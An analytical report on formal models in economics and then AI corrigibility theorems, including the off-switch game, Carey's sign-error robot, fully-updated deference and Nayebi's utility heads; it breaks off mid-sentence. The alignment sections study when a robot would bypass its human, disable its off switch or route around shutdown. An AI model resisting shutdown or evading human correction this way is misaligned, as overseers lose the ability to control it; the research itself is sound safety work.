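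One of Maskin's assumptions, a continuum of voters, is an idealization, and he left open whether his result holds for a finite number. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, showed that it does if one adds a condition that the voting method isn't overly sensitive to a small change in voters' preferences. Mathematics can often settle whether a result holds without an idealization, as it could here, but it can't settle whether strength of feeling ought to count in an election. Maskin acknowledges that some people think it shouldn't, and replies that it is central to much of welfare economics, where the "candidates" are policies.

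## Formal models in economics, 1953 to 2020: the argument over unrealistic assumptions

Most of the conditions in Arrow's theorem concern what a voting method should do, but economists' models of markets rest mainly on descriptions: consumers have consistent preferences, firms maximize profit, and no buyer or seller is large enough to influence a price. The economists who use these descriptions know that many of them are false. Since the 1950s they have argued about what a valid deduction from false premises can teach about a real economy.

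### Friedman's defence

In the 1930s and 1940s, some economists asked businesspeople how they set prices and found that few did the calculations in the textbook theory of the firm. Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay, "The Methodology of Positive Economics", that these answers were irrelevant to judging the theory, because economists should judge a theory by whether it predicts well enough for their purpose, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. He expected the most important theories to have very inaccurate assumptions, because a good theory explains a great deal while leaving out most of the detail.

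Milton Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots well by assuming that he plays as if he knew the relevant formulas and could solve them instantly, even though he can't.

Part of Friedman's argument is uncontroversial. Every model leaves something out, so anyone who insisted on complete realism would have to reject them all. The rest of his argument is harder to interpret. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, argues that readers can build several different positions from the essay's ambiguous and inconsistent parts.

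The finance economist Pfleiderer (2014), in *Camaleones*, shows where a literal reading leads. Suppose we try to predict whether US inflation will rise or fall next year using 100,000 variables that have nothing to do with it. If each has an even chance of being right every year, about 98 will have a perfect record after ten years. One might be the average height of the men who won Oscars the year before. Nobody would set interest rates by it, because nobody can think of a believable way for actors' heights to affect prices. We could also check whether shops look up actors' heights before changing their prices, but the literal reading rules out that check because it tests an assumption.

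The philosopher Daniel Hausman made a related objection by comparing a model to a used car. A test drive covers only a few roads on one day, so a buyer who wants to know how the car will do on others has reason to look under the bonnet. This seems to me the main objection to Friedman's rule, because a new policy often creates conditions in which the model has no record of predictions.

Pfleiderer also explains why the billiard example works so well. A player who practises for 10,000 hours at 100 shots an hour takes a million shots and sees the result of each almost at once. Physicists know the size of the table and the rules of the game. By contrast, some models of corporate borrowing assume that finance directors act as if they were solving equations that take a researcher weeks or months to program. A finance director makes only a few big borrowing decisions a year and may never find out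 whether they were right. An "as if" assumption is therefore a claim about what people have had a chance to learn, and it needs evidence.

himaginary (2014), in *カメレオン*, a Japanese economics blog, quotes Paul Krugman's comment on Pfleiderer's essay: the question is whether an assumption is "realistic enough for what I'm trying to do". Friedman would have agreed, but he thought that only the predictions could answer it.

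### A proof that markets can clear

In the 1870s Léon Walras described an economy as a system of equations, one for each market, but he had no proof that any set of prices could solve them all at once. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu supplied one in 1954. Their main assumptions were:

- There is a finite list of goods, and each has a market. Wheat delivered next year counts as a different good from wheat today, and people can already trade it.
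- Consumers have consistent preferences that change continuously, never have enough of everything, and like a mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse of the two. Each starts with some of every good.
- Firms have no economies of scale.
- Everyone takes prices as given, and nobody affects anyone else except through prices.

They concluded that at some list of prices, everybody's best choices are compatible, meaning that no good is in short supply and any good left over is free.

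The proof is easiest to follow when demand changes continuously with prices. Let $z_i(p)$ be the excess demand for good $i$ at the price list $p$, meaning the amount people want minus the amount available. Only relative prices matter, so we can scale the prices to add up to 1. Now raise the price of whatever is scarce, and rescale:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i + \max(0, z_i(p))}{1 + \sum_j \max(0, z_j(p))}.$$

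Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one price list unchanged. At that list, $p_i \sum_j \max(0,z_j) = \max(0,z_i)$ for every good. Multiplying both sides by $z_i$ and summing over all goods makes the left side zero, because people spend exactly their budgets and so $\sum_i p_i z_i = 0$. The right side becomes a sum of squares, one for each scarce good. This sum must also be zero, so no good is scarce.

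The argument fails without its assumption about economies of scale. Suppose a firm needs 10 hours of labour to design a product and then one hour to make each unit. If the price of a unit is no higher than the hourly wage, the firm loses money by making any, so it makes none. If the price is higher, every extra unit adds to its profit, so it wants to make an unlimited number, and no price would lead it to make, say, 50. Software, medicines and aircraft are somewhat like this.

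The economist Frank Hahn defended the theorem as a way of testing claims about real markets. If someone claimed that we can leave the conservation of oil to the market, for example, Hahn could reply that the theorem requires a market today for oil delivered decades from now, and there isn't one. The person could then no longer appeal to the theorem, though it doesn't prove that the market will fail.

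### What rationality leaves open

Arrow and Debreu had proved only that equilibrium prices exist. Many economists hoped to show that there was only one set of such prices, and that prices would move towards it. In 1960 Herbert Scarf built examples in which prices circle the equilibrium forever, but these could have been unusual cases.

Between 1972 and 1974 Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu proved that they were not. If consumers are rational in the standard sense, total excess demand changes continuously with prices, stays the same if all prices double, and has a total value of zero. They showed that, as long as no price is close to zero, rationality implies essentially nothing else about total excess demand. For any function with these properties, there is an economy of rational consumers that produces it, with no more consumers than goods.

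For example, take two goods, let $p$ be the price of the first in terms of the second, and suppose that between 0.1 and 10 the excess demand for the first is

$$z(p) = -(p - \tfrac{1}{2})(p-1)(p-2).$$

A market with only two rational consumers can clear at three different prices: 1/2, 1 and 2. If shortages push the price up and surpluses push it down, a small disturbance at a price of 1 will send it up to 2 or down to 1/2.

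This narrowed the dispute, because nobody could still argue that markets settle at a single equilibrium merely because people are rational. Defenders of the conclusion needed another premise, such as that a rise in one good's price always increases demand for every other good. That premise guarantees a single equilibrium, and researchers can check it. Werner Hildenbrand used British and French survey data to look for helpful regularities in how spending varies between households. In 1996 Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin added the qualification that rationality does have consequences that data could contradict if we can observe individual incomes as well as prices.

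### Modigliani and Miller

Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller proved in 1958 that a company's value doesn't depend on whether it raises money by borrowing or by selling shares. Their result holds if there are no taxes, bankruptcy costs nothing, investors can borrow as cheaply as companies, everyone has the same information, and the choice doesn't affect how managers run the business.

Suppose two companies always earn the same amount as each other, on average 100 a year. Company U has no debt and is worth 1,000. Company L has borrowed 500 at 5%, so it pays 25 a year in interest. Suppose also that L's shares sell for 600, so its shares and debt are together worth 1,100. A woman who owns a tenth of those shares gets 7.5 in an average year. She could sell them for 60, borrow 50 at 5%, and buy a tenth of U for 100. She would receive 10 from U in an average year and pay 2.5 in interest, so she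 would still get 7.5, and she would have 10 in cash left over. The two incomes match in both good and bad years, as long as L can pay its interest. Other shareholders will also want to switch, until L's shares fall to 500 and the two companies are worth the same.

Now add a 20% tax on profits, with interest deductible. U pays 20 and has 80 left for its investors. L pays tax on only 75, which comes to 15, and has 85 left for its lenders and shareholders. If the extra 5 a year lasts forever, it is worth 100 at an interest rate of 5%. In general,

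$$V_L = V_U + tD,$$

where $V_L$ and $V_U$ are the values of the two companies, $t$ is the tax rate and $D$ is L's debt. Modigliani and Miller got the tax case wrong in 1958 and published a correction in 1963.

The formula implies that companies should borrow as much as they can, but most don't. Economists therefore went through the other premises.

Alan Kraus and Robert Litzenberger (1973) added a cost of bankruptcy. In the example, another 300 of debt saves tax worth 60, so borrowing it is worthwhile only if the expected cost of bankruptcy rises by less than 60. Jerold Warner (1977) measured the legal and administrative part of this cost for bankrupt American railroads and found that it was about 5% of their value just before they filed. Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976) let borrowing change behaviour. In their model, the owners of a company deep in debt may gamble, because the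 lenders bear much of any loss. Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf (1984) dropped the assumption that managers and investors have the same information. Managers have most reason to sell shares when they know the shares are overpriced, so investors should lower their valuation of a company when it announces a sale, and share prices usually do fall on such news.

Pfleiderer values the original theorem because it identifies what would have to be true for borrowing not to matter, and so lists the things that could make it matter. The argument moved from whether the premises were realistic, which they plainly weren't, to how much the failure of each premise mattered.

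A cost to a bank's owners may not be a cost to society. Bankers often object that they cannot rely more on shareholders' money because it is expensive, and that the theorem is no answer because its assumptions are false. *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation* (Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues, 2013) argues that shareholders' money is not expensive for society. Taxes are part of the reason. In the tax example, L's investors gain 5 a year because the government loses 5. This gives a bank's owners a good reason to prefer debt, but society as a whole gains nothing.

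### What can a false model teach?

George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market is a good case for comparing three answers. Suppose cars are worth between \$0 and \$2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer. Only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price of \$1,000, owners offer only the cars they value at \$1,000 or less. Those cars are worth \$500 on average to their owners and \$750 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay \$1,000. At \$600, the average car on offer is worth only \$450 to a buyer. The same happens at every price, so nobody in the model trades even though every car would be worth more to a buyer, whereas real used cars do sell.

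In "Credible Worlds" (2000) the economist Robert Sugden compared such models to realistic novels. Akerlof invented a market that could exist, with people who behave in believable ways. If we saw hidden defects spoil trade in several real towns, we would expect the same in another town. Sugden thought we can draw a weaker inference of the same kind from an imaginary town. It is hard to judge how much weaker, because a story can be believable without resembling anything that happens often.

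The philosopher Nancy Cartwright was more doubtful in "The Vanity of Rigour in Economics" (2007). Galileo rolled balls down smooth slopes to remove friction and see what gravity does alone, and gravity does the same thing elsewhere. Economic models resemble such experiments, but economics has few general principles, so economists have to add many specific assumptions before they can deduce anything. The conclusion may then come from those assumptions instead of the cause the economists wanted to study.

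We can test this worry by changing the numbers in the used-car example. If the cars are worth between \$1,000 and \$2,000 to their owners, and nothing else changes, every owner will sell at \$2,000. Buyers will pay that price because the average car is worth \$2,250 to them. Every car also sells if we keep the original range but make cars worth 2.5 times as much to buyers as to owners. Quality is just as hidden in these versions, so Akerlof's total collapse depended on the particular numbers. But the owner of the best car still gets less than a buyer would pay if quality were visible. Cartwright's criticism therefore applies more to the total collapse than to this weaker conclusion, and we can tell the two apart by varying the assumptions.

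Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler argued in "Economic Models as Analogies" (2014) that economists often use a model as one more case to compare with the situation they are studying. Someone thinking about health insurance may recall the model of the used-car market, because people who expect to be ill are the most eager to buy insurance, just as owners of bad cars are the most eager to sell. On this view the model needn't be a true general law. But someone then has to judge whether the resemblance is close enough, and the proof doesn't help with that judgment. The account describes fairly well how economists talk, but it makes it hard for a model to be wrong, because its defenders can always blame a failed prediction on a bad analogy.

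In a later paper the same four economists described how their colleagues justify models that neither predict nor recommend anything, but declined to say which justifications were good. Sugden (2023), in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, defends work that explores whether a set of concepts is consistent, such as Robert Aumann's 1987 model of rational players, even if the model describes no real people. He sees little or no scientific value in starting with an awkward fact about behaviour and searching for any assumptions, however unrealistic, that reconcile it with the standard theory.

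His contrasting example is the finding that people demand much more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Orthodox economists suggested that survey respondents had no reason to answer truthfully, or that the gap reflected differences in income. Sugden and other behavioural economists controlled for income and ran experiments with real goods and incentives, but the gap remained. They then changed the theory so that preferences could depend on what a person already has.

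### Romer on words and symbols

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), the growth theorist Paul Romer accused several prominent colleagues, including his former adviser Robert Lucas, of "mathiness", his term for writing papers in which the words and the equations don't match. In this report's terms, mathiness is mostly a failure of statement fidelity.

One of Romer's examples is a paper by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott that includes an input to production called "location". It has no unit of measurement, and nobody could observe it. They assume that a country's supply of location is proportional to its population, and Romer asks whether an extra 70-year-old adds as much location as an extra 5-year-old.

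His more technical example is from Lucas and Benjamin Moll. They proved that growth converges to a positive rate $\gamma$ if knowledge is initially distributed in a certain way. Because this premise is hard to justify, they offered an alternative. Knowledge is bounded at first, but new knowledge arrives at an arbitrarily low rate $\beta$, and they called this version "observationally equivalent". Romer replied that the answer depends on the order in which one takes two limits:

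$$\lim_{\beta \to 0}\,\lim_{T \to \infty} g = \gamma, \qquad \lim_{T \to \infty}\,\lim_{\beta \to 0} g = 0,$$

where $g$ is the growth rate at date $T$.

In a simplified version, growth is zero until the first new discovery and 2% a year afterwards, and discoveries arrive on average once every 1,000 years. Expected growth is almost exactly 2% after 10,000 years, but only about 0.2% after 100 years, and closer to zero if discoveries are rarer still. Observers measure growth at a particular date, so they could easily tell the two economies apart. Romer seems right about this. Both limits are mathematically correct, but it is a mistake to call the economies "observationally equivalent".

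Romer separates mathiness from ordinary errors. A proof in a 2009 paper by Lucas required a fraction to be less than 1, but a formula on the same page implied that it was greater than 1. Romer calls this an easy slip and worries more that no colleague, referee or editor caught it. A proof assistant would have detected this contradiction but accepted "location", which it would treat only as the name of a variable.

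The same 2009 paper claims, in words, that knowledge embodied in books and machines cannot by itself sustain growth. Brad DeLong points out in Equitable Growth's *Over at Project Syndicate* that this is true only in models where the return on that kind of capital eventually falls to zero. Romer's counterexample is any model in which the variety of machines keeps growing.

The underlying dispute was over Arrow and Debreu's premise that firms take prices as given, which Romer's opponents wanted to keep. But a firm that must sell phones for what it costs to make one more can never recover the cost of designing them, so firms have no financial reason to invent anything. Romer preferred to assume that inventors can charge more. In his simple example, getting prices slightly wrong matters much less than ignoring that everyone can use the same design. Charging twice the cost of production reduces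 the benefit of mobile phones by a quarter, while extending the market from a village of 100 people to a world of 10 billion multiplies it by 100 million.

Romer also attributed his opponents' style to academic politics. That claim is harder to establish than a mistaken limit, and his examples don't depend on it. Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics* collects other replies. Joshua Gans thought a few anecdotes could not show that the problem was spreading, and that someone should test whether it was. Chris House accepted loose reasoning about side issues but not about a paper's main point. Noah Smith thought Romer's criticism was too narrow, because nearly all famous macroeconomics papers contain equations that don't match anything observable.

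The label is also easy to turn back on the people who use it. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman used a formula in which wealth divided by income equals the saving rate divided by the growth rate, so that wealth doubles relative to income if growth halves. Romer, following Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, noted that this assumes a fixed saving rate net of depreciation. If that net rate is 10%, depreciation is 3%, and growth falls from 3% to 1.5%, people must raise their total saving from 18% to 25% of total income. DeLong replied in Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* that Krusell and Smith's algebra was what had lost touch with the world. Nobody disputed the arithmetic. The useful question is how people change their saving when growth slows, which data can help answer.

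Romer feared that mathiness could ruin economic theory the way bad cars ruin the used-car market in Akerlof's model. Readers who can't tell good mathematics from bad will trust neither, and careful authors will stop taking the trouble. He said a careful reader has to verify that the formal argument is correct, that the words match the symbols, and that the concepts have implications for measurement. Machine checking makes the first easy to verify, so readers could trust a paper's proof entirely and still find the other two as hard to judge as before.

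### Pfleiderer's chameleons

Pfleiderer's *Chameleons* (2020) is about models whose conclusions people apply to the real world even though their assumptions have doubtful connections to it. He accepts what he calls bookshelf models, which explore what follows from a set of assumptions, but objects when someone presents one as a guide to policy and then answers criticism of its assumptions by saying it was only a model.

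The change can happen without anyone being dishonest. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss 2014) picks out one passage as the essence of the essay. In it, an economist called Q proves that X follows from certain assumptions, and others write "Q shows that X". After a while people stop mentioning the assumptions and treat X as a plausible statement about the world until somebody disproves it.

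His main example is "Why High Leverage is Optimal for Banks", which Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz circulated in 2012. Leverage means funding a bank with debt, including deposits, instead of shareholders' money. Their model excludes taxes, deposit insurance, conflicts of interest and other distortions, and its main results are for banks whose assets carry no risk. Customers value deposits because they can withdraw them at any time, so a bank in the model gains in proportion to the share of its assets that deposits fund, and the best share is 100%.

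Adding a cost that the model leaves out can change its answer. Let $s$ be the share of debt and let the benefit also be $s$, so that the best choice is $s = 1$. If more debt also makes failure more likely, at an expected cost of $s^2$, the net benefit is $s - s^2$, which is greatest at $s = 1/2$. Both calculations are valid, but this cost is invented, so the second answer is no better than the first as advice to a real bank. Only facts about bank failures could favour one over the other.

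DeAngelo and Stulz said openly that their model ignored important influences on real banks. Like the economists who added a tax to Modigliani and Miller's theorem, they started from a case where debt doesn't matter and introduced one reason for it to matter. Their work supports the conclusion that customers' demand for deposits is a reason for banks to have more debt. The paper's title goes further, to the claim that high leverage is optimal, which also depends on all the other reasons debt matters. *The Economist* missed this distinction in September 2013, when it reported that DeAngelo and Stulz "show" that banks are better off highly leveraged.

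Pfleiderer's other banking example is the idea that short-term debt disciplines managers. In a model by Charles Calomiris and Charles Kahn, a banker might run off with the money, so depositors keep watch and withdraw in time. In one by Douglas Diamond and Raghuram Rajan, a banker might threaten to stop collecting loans unless investors pay more, but the danger of a bank run makes the threat too costly. People have cited these papers to argue against requiring banks to get more of their funding from shareholders.

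JPMorgan Chase lost \$6.2 billion on bad trades in 2012, and no run followed. So its chief executive could presumably have demanded an extra \$6.2 billion for his team without causing one. Fear of a run therefore can't explain why he didn't. One could object that the shareholders would have replaced him, so he could have extracted no more than the cost of finding someone else. Pfleiderer replies that this weakens the theory further, because a smaller demand would be even less likely to start a run. Admati and Hellwig (2013), in *Does Debt Discipline Bankers?*, also find the theory's assumptions about information and the cost of bank failures unrealistic.

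### The real-world filter

Pfleiderer wants a model's premises to pass what he calls a real-world filter before anyone applies the model. He asks whether the assumptions that drive the result agree with what we already know, and whether the model includes the forces we have good reason to think are important. He then asks whether people can do what the model requires of them, and whether we would see signs of its mechanism elsewhere if it were at work. Microsoft's programmers, for example, could also threaten to stop work halfway through an operating system, yet Microsoft doesn't make itself fragile to discourage them.

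Someone who assumes that whatever banks do must be efficient can generally find assumptions that would make it so. The fact that banks use a lot of short-term debt can't count as evidence for assumptions chosen in this way, because quite different ones would explain it equally well.

Some economists will find the filter too subjective. Pfleiderer answers that it works like a Bayesian prior, the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing new data. Reasonable people have different priors, but none of them starts out thinking that actors' heights are as likely as central banks to determine inflation.

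Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, object that economists should test doubtful models rigorously instead of rejecting them in advance. This is good advice when decisive data exist, but Pfleiderer doubts that they often do. To test whether short-term debt disciplines managers, for example, we would need an outside event that changed how banks fund themselves and affected their performance only through that change. He also invents a theory that banks have complicated debts to keep their managers too busy to commit fraud. The theory predicts that debts will become more complicated when opportunities for fraud increase. This can be tested, but few people would spend a year doing it, and a regulator who has to set a rule this year can't wait for the results.

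Still, background knowledge can be wrong, so a strict filter might remove a model that is surprising but true. Quantum mechanics conflicts with common sense more than any theory of banking does. Pfleiderer replies that physicists have confirmed its predictions to many decimal places in a huge number of experiments, and that it contradicts nothing else they know about electrons. Economists have much less data, and they can ask a finance director what she was trying to do.

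Applying the filter requires knowledge that no proof contains. A proof assistant could list every premise that DeAngelo and Stulz's theorem uses, which would help, especially in a complicated model where a doubtful assumption is easy to miss. But it could not identify what the model leaves out. If a model omits government guarantees, the omission does not make any line of the proof false, and only someone who knows how governments treat failing banks will notice it.

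## Theorems that rest on a model of human preferences, 2016 to 2025

Like economic models of consumers, several theorems about AI alignment include assumptions about what people want. They assume, for example, that the person an AI system serves has stable preferences and that her choices reveal them. The best-known of these theorems concerns whether the system would let her switch it off.

### The off-switch game

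Before 2016, people argued informally about whether a machine would resist being shut down. Some saw no reason for it to resist unless someone had programmed it to protect itself. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that self-preservation helps with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned the question into a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. She knows $U$ and the robot doesn't, but the robot's only goal is to benefit her. It has three possible moves:

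- It can act at once and bypass her, which yields $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, so that she can allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human allows the action if $U$ is positive and stops it if $U$ is negative, so waiting yields $\max(U,0)$. This is at least $U$ and at least 0 in every case, so the same holds on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

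The right-hand side is the value of the better of the two alternatives to waiting. So the robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

For example, suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 8 − 4 = 4. Waiting is worth 8, because the human switches the robot off when $U$ is −20. If lightning switched the robot off half the time instead, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to shield itself. Waiting is worth more with the human because her decision to switch the robot off depends on $U$.

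The inequality is beyond dispute, and it shows that a machine pursuing a goal need not resist shutdown. Later arguments were about its premises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues began by letting the human make mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability $e$ in the example, waiting is worth

$$8(1-e) - 4e = 8 - 12e,$$

and the robot prefers to bypass her once $e$ exceeds 1/3. This isn't always bad. They imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

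A more confident robot tolerates fewer human mistakes. If it is certain that $U$ is +10, waiting is worth $10(1-e)$ and acting immediately is worth 10, so it will bypass anyone who might be wrong. This conclusion is right, although the formula printed for this case has its two halves swapped, an error that a proof assistant would have caught.

They also derived a general formula for the advantage of waiting when the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

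$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The more strongly her approval responds to the action's value, the more reason uncertainty gives the robot to wait. But designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use to her.

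*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the idealized normal distribution and the particular formula for human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved, in another version of the game, that a robot facing an imperfect human will keep its off switch only if the robot is uncertain.

### A sign error

The robot also needs the right kind of uncertainty. Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how one programming error can remove the incentive to defer. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory of machines that learn a person's goals from her behaviour.

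In Carey's game, a safe option pays the human 1 and a risky one pays $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky payoff as $2 + 52\theta$. This robot is uncertain about $\theta$, as it should be under the theory, but it calculates a risky payoff of at least 2 for either value, so no order can change its choice. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, and the human loses 50. These losses average 2.5 per game, and she can never win more than 2.

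Adding an off switch just before the loss doesn't help, since the faulty robot ignores it for the same reason. If the designers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can order the safe option, shut down any robot that disobeys, and average 0.9. But a faulty robot will take any route it can find that avoids the switch. The designers could offer a large reward for shutting down, but then the working robots shut down too. If they instead make the reward exactly equal to what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, a slight gain or loss from avoiding the switch determines whether it accepts shutdown.

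Carey accepted the earlier theorems but pointed out that they assume the robot has correct beliefs. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proved that, under this assumption, a robot that departs from the human's orders serves her at least as well, on average, as one that obeys them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether such disobedience is desirable, as Milli's group thought, or a flaw, as Carey did. Carey seems right about off switches, because people need one most when they have got something else wrong. He wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately and that would work even if the rest of the system had serious errors.

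Milli's group had proposed a safeguard in which the robot follows orders for a trial period, then uses its own judgement only if it predicted those orders accurately. Carey replied with the example of a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same. It predicts every order perfectly during the trial, and afterwards always takes the bad action.

### When the robot has nothing left to learn

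Even a robot without errors may stop deferring to humans as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this objection to the research programme of Russell's group at Berkeley. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts the dispute.

In the numerical example, suppose that after long observation the robot raises its probability that the action is good from 0.8 to 0.99. It will now bypass any human who errs more than about 2% of the time, down from 33%. If the robot has learned the truth, bypassing the human is in her interest, as with the toddler's car. If it learned from a flawed model, its confidence is misplaced and she can no longer correct it. So the objection is most serious when combined with Carey's. The 2022 post imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is still uncertain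 about the colour, but that gives it no reason to ask whether humans want the paperclips.

The robot might also learn about $U$ from a source other than the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that it could then disable the switch, find out $U$ and decide for itself. If finding out $U$ lowers the payoff by $c$, this is worth $8 - c$, compared with $8 - 12e$ for waiting. With a human who errs 5% of the time, the robot bypasses her whenever $c$ is below 0.6. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both the robot's calibration and what other information is available. It conjectures that real AI systems will usually treat their goals as settled, but discusses Paul Christiano's rival view that training which rewards deference could make deference stable. Experiments can bear on this disagreement because it is partly about what training produces.

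*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an AI might not value learning, or might not learn our actual preferences. An agent that judges each option by its worst possible outcome illustrates the first possibility. Consulting a human who errs 1% of the time is worth 7.88 on average but could still end at −20, so the agent would switch itself off instead, which is harmless but makes it useless.

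### What the human cannot see

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption. In their main example, a human asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains some code, either legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays:

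| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. When the assistant asks, the human then knows the code is modern, so she still allows it only on version 2.0, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

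Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to defer if it observes everything the human observes, and can always defer if she observes everything it does. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always defers if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, but sometimes bypasses her if she sees the full number. Her extra information raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3.

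Bypassing her may not be a failure in these examples, because it benefits her and the assistant wants exactly what she wants. Someone who values human control for its own sake, and not only as protection against misaligned machines, will still object. If the assistant can report the type of code, it can always defer, and the average in the first example is 2. But when communication is limited, adding a single possible message can change the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting, as it does in one construction.

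### Nayebi's five utility heads

By 2025 there were objections about the human's competence and the robot's beliefs, confidence and private information. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposed rewarding deference directly instead.

The target comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, who called an agent corrigible if it shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing its shutdown button, doesn't press the button itself, creates only agents that also obey, and otherwise does its job. Nayebi's agent adds up five weighted scores, or "utility heads". The last column gives an example of weights that satisfy his conditions.

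| Head | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting or switching off unasked | 100 |
| Switch access | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise down to −1 | 50 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 40 |
| Low impact | 0 if various other goals remain as achievable as before, otherwise down to −1 | 30 |
| Task | Between −1 and +1 | 1 |

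The weights put the heads in strict order. The agent gains 200 on the first head by waiting instead of acting. Waiting can't hurt it on the second head, and can lose it at most 80 + 30 + 2 = 112 on the other three. Waiting therefore scores at least 88 higher than acting, whatever the task. In the same way, telling the truth has a margin of at least 48. If the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.1, avoiding impact has a margin of at least 1. These three margins are called $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$.

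This answers several of the earlier objections. The agent's deference doesn't depend on uncertainty, so it doesn't weaken as the agent learns more. The agent waits even if the human is often wrong. The argument is the same for every distribution of information, so the agent waits with legacy code as well as modern code. The proof uses only the size of the task score, so a sign error in that score, like the one in Carey's example, doesn't affect deference.

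A sign error in the first head would be disastrous, since the agent would lose 100 by waiting. But designers need to get much less right than in the off-switch game. They have to specify waiting, switch access, truth and impact correctly, but they can be quite wrong about what the human values. This is closer to the small, separately verified module that Carey wanted, although truth and impact are hard to specify.

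Once the agent has waited for the human's answer, the rules of the game make it obey. If the human answers "off", the game moves to a shutdown state and the agent has no move left to refuse. The model therefore doesn't cover a real system that asks permission and then ignores the answer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) similarly objects that the original off-switch game's result requires leaving the agent and the shutdown signal out of the description of the world. It proposes an alternative way to modify an agent's goals that works when the agent knows that it exists. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the agent explicit moves to block or cause a shutdown.

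Nayebi also proves that no agent maximizing a single reward can be corrigible in every environment of a certain class, which includes environments where the agent can overwrite its reward with a higher one. His own agent also maximizes a single number, the sum of the five scores. It avoids the impossibility partly because his later theorems cap each round's reward, which excludes such overwriting. The paper's February 2026 version adds a penalty for changes to the agent's values.

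### What the error bounds cover

A trained system would only approximate these scores. Nayebi's second theorem bounds the probability that the agent fails to wait, lies or has an avoidable impact in a single round:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ measures how far the agent falls short of the best policy, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned total score. With the example weights, the first bracket is about 1.03. If the agent plans perfectly and its learned score is never wrong by more than 0.01, it fails at most 4.1% of the time. Keeping the error that small is demanding, since a good round scores about 140.

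The abstract describes the errors as mean-squared errors, which are averages, but the theorem requires a limit on the worst-case error. Suppose the learned score is exact except in one case out of 10,000, where it is wrong by 2. The mean-squared error is 0.0004, but the worst error is 2, and the bound on the failure probability exceeds 1. This is a failure of statement fidelity, because ordinary machine learning aims at low average error, and limiting the worst-case error is much harder.

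The third theorem extends the result to $T$ rounds, with the rewards of each later round multiplied by a further discount factor $\gamma$. It also covers agents that create other agents, by making the new ones inherit the same five heads. Three parts of it need attention:

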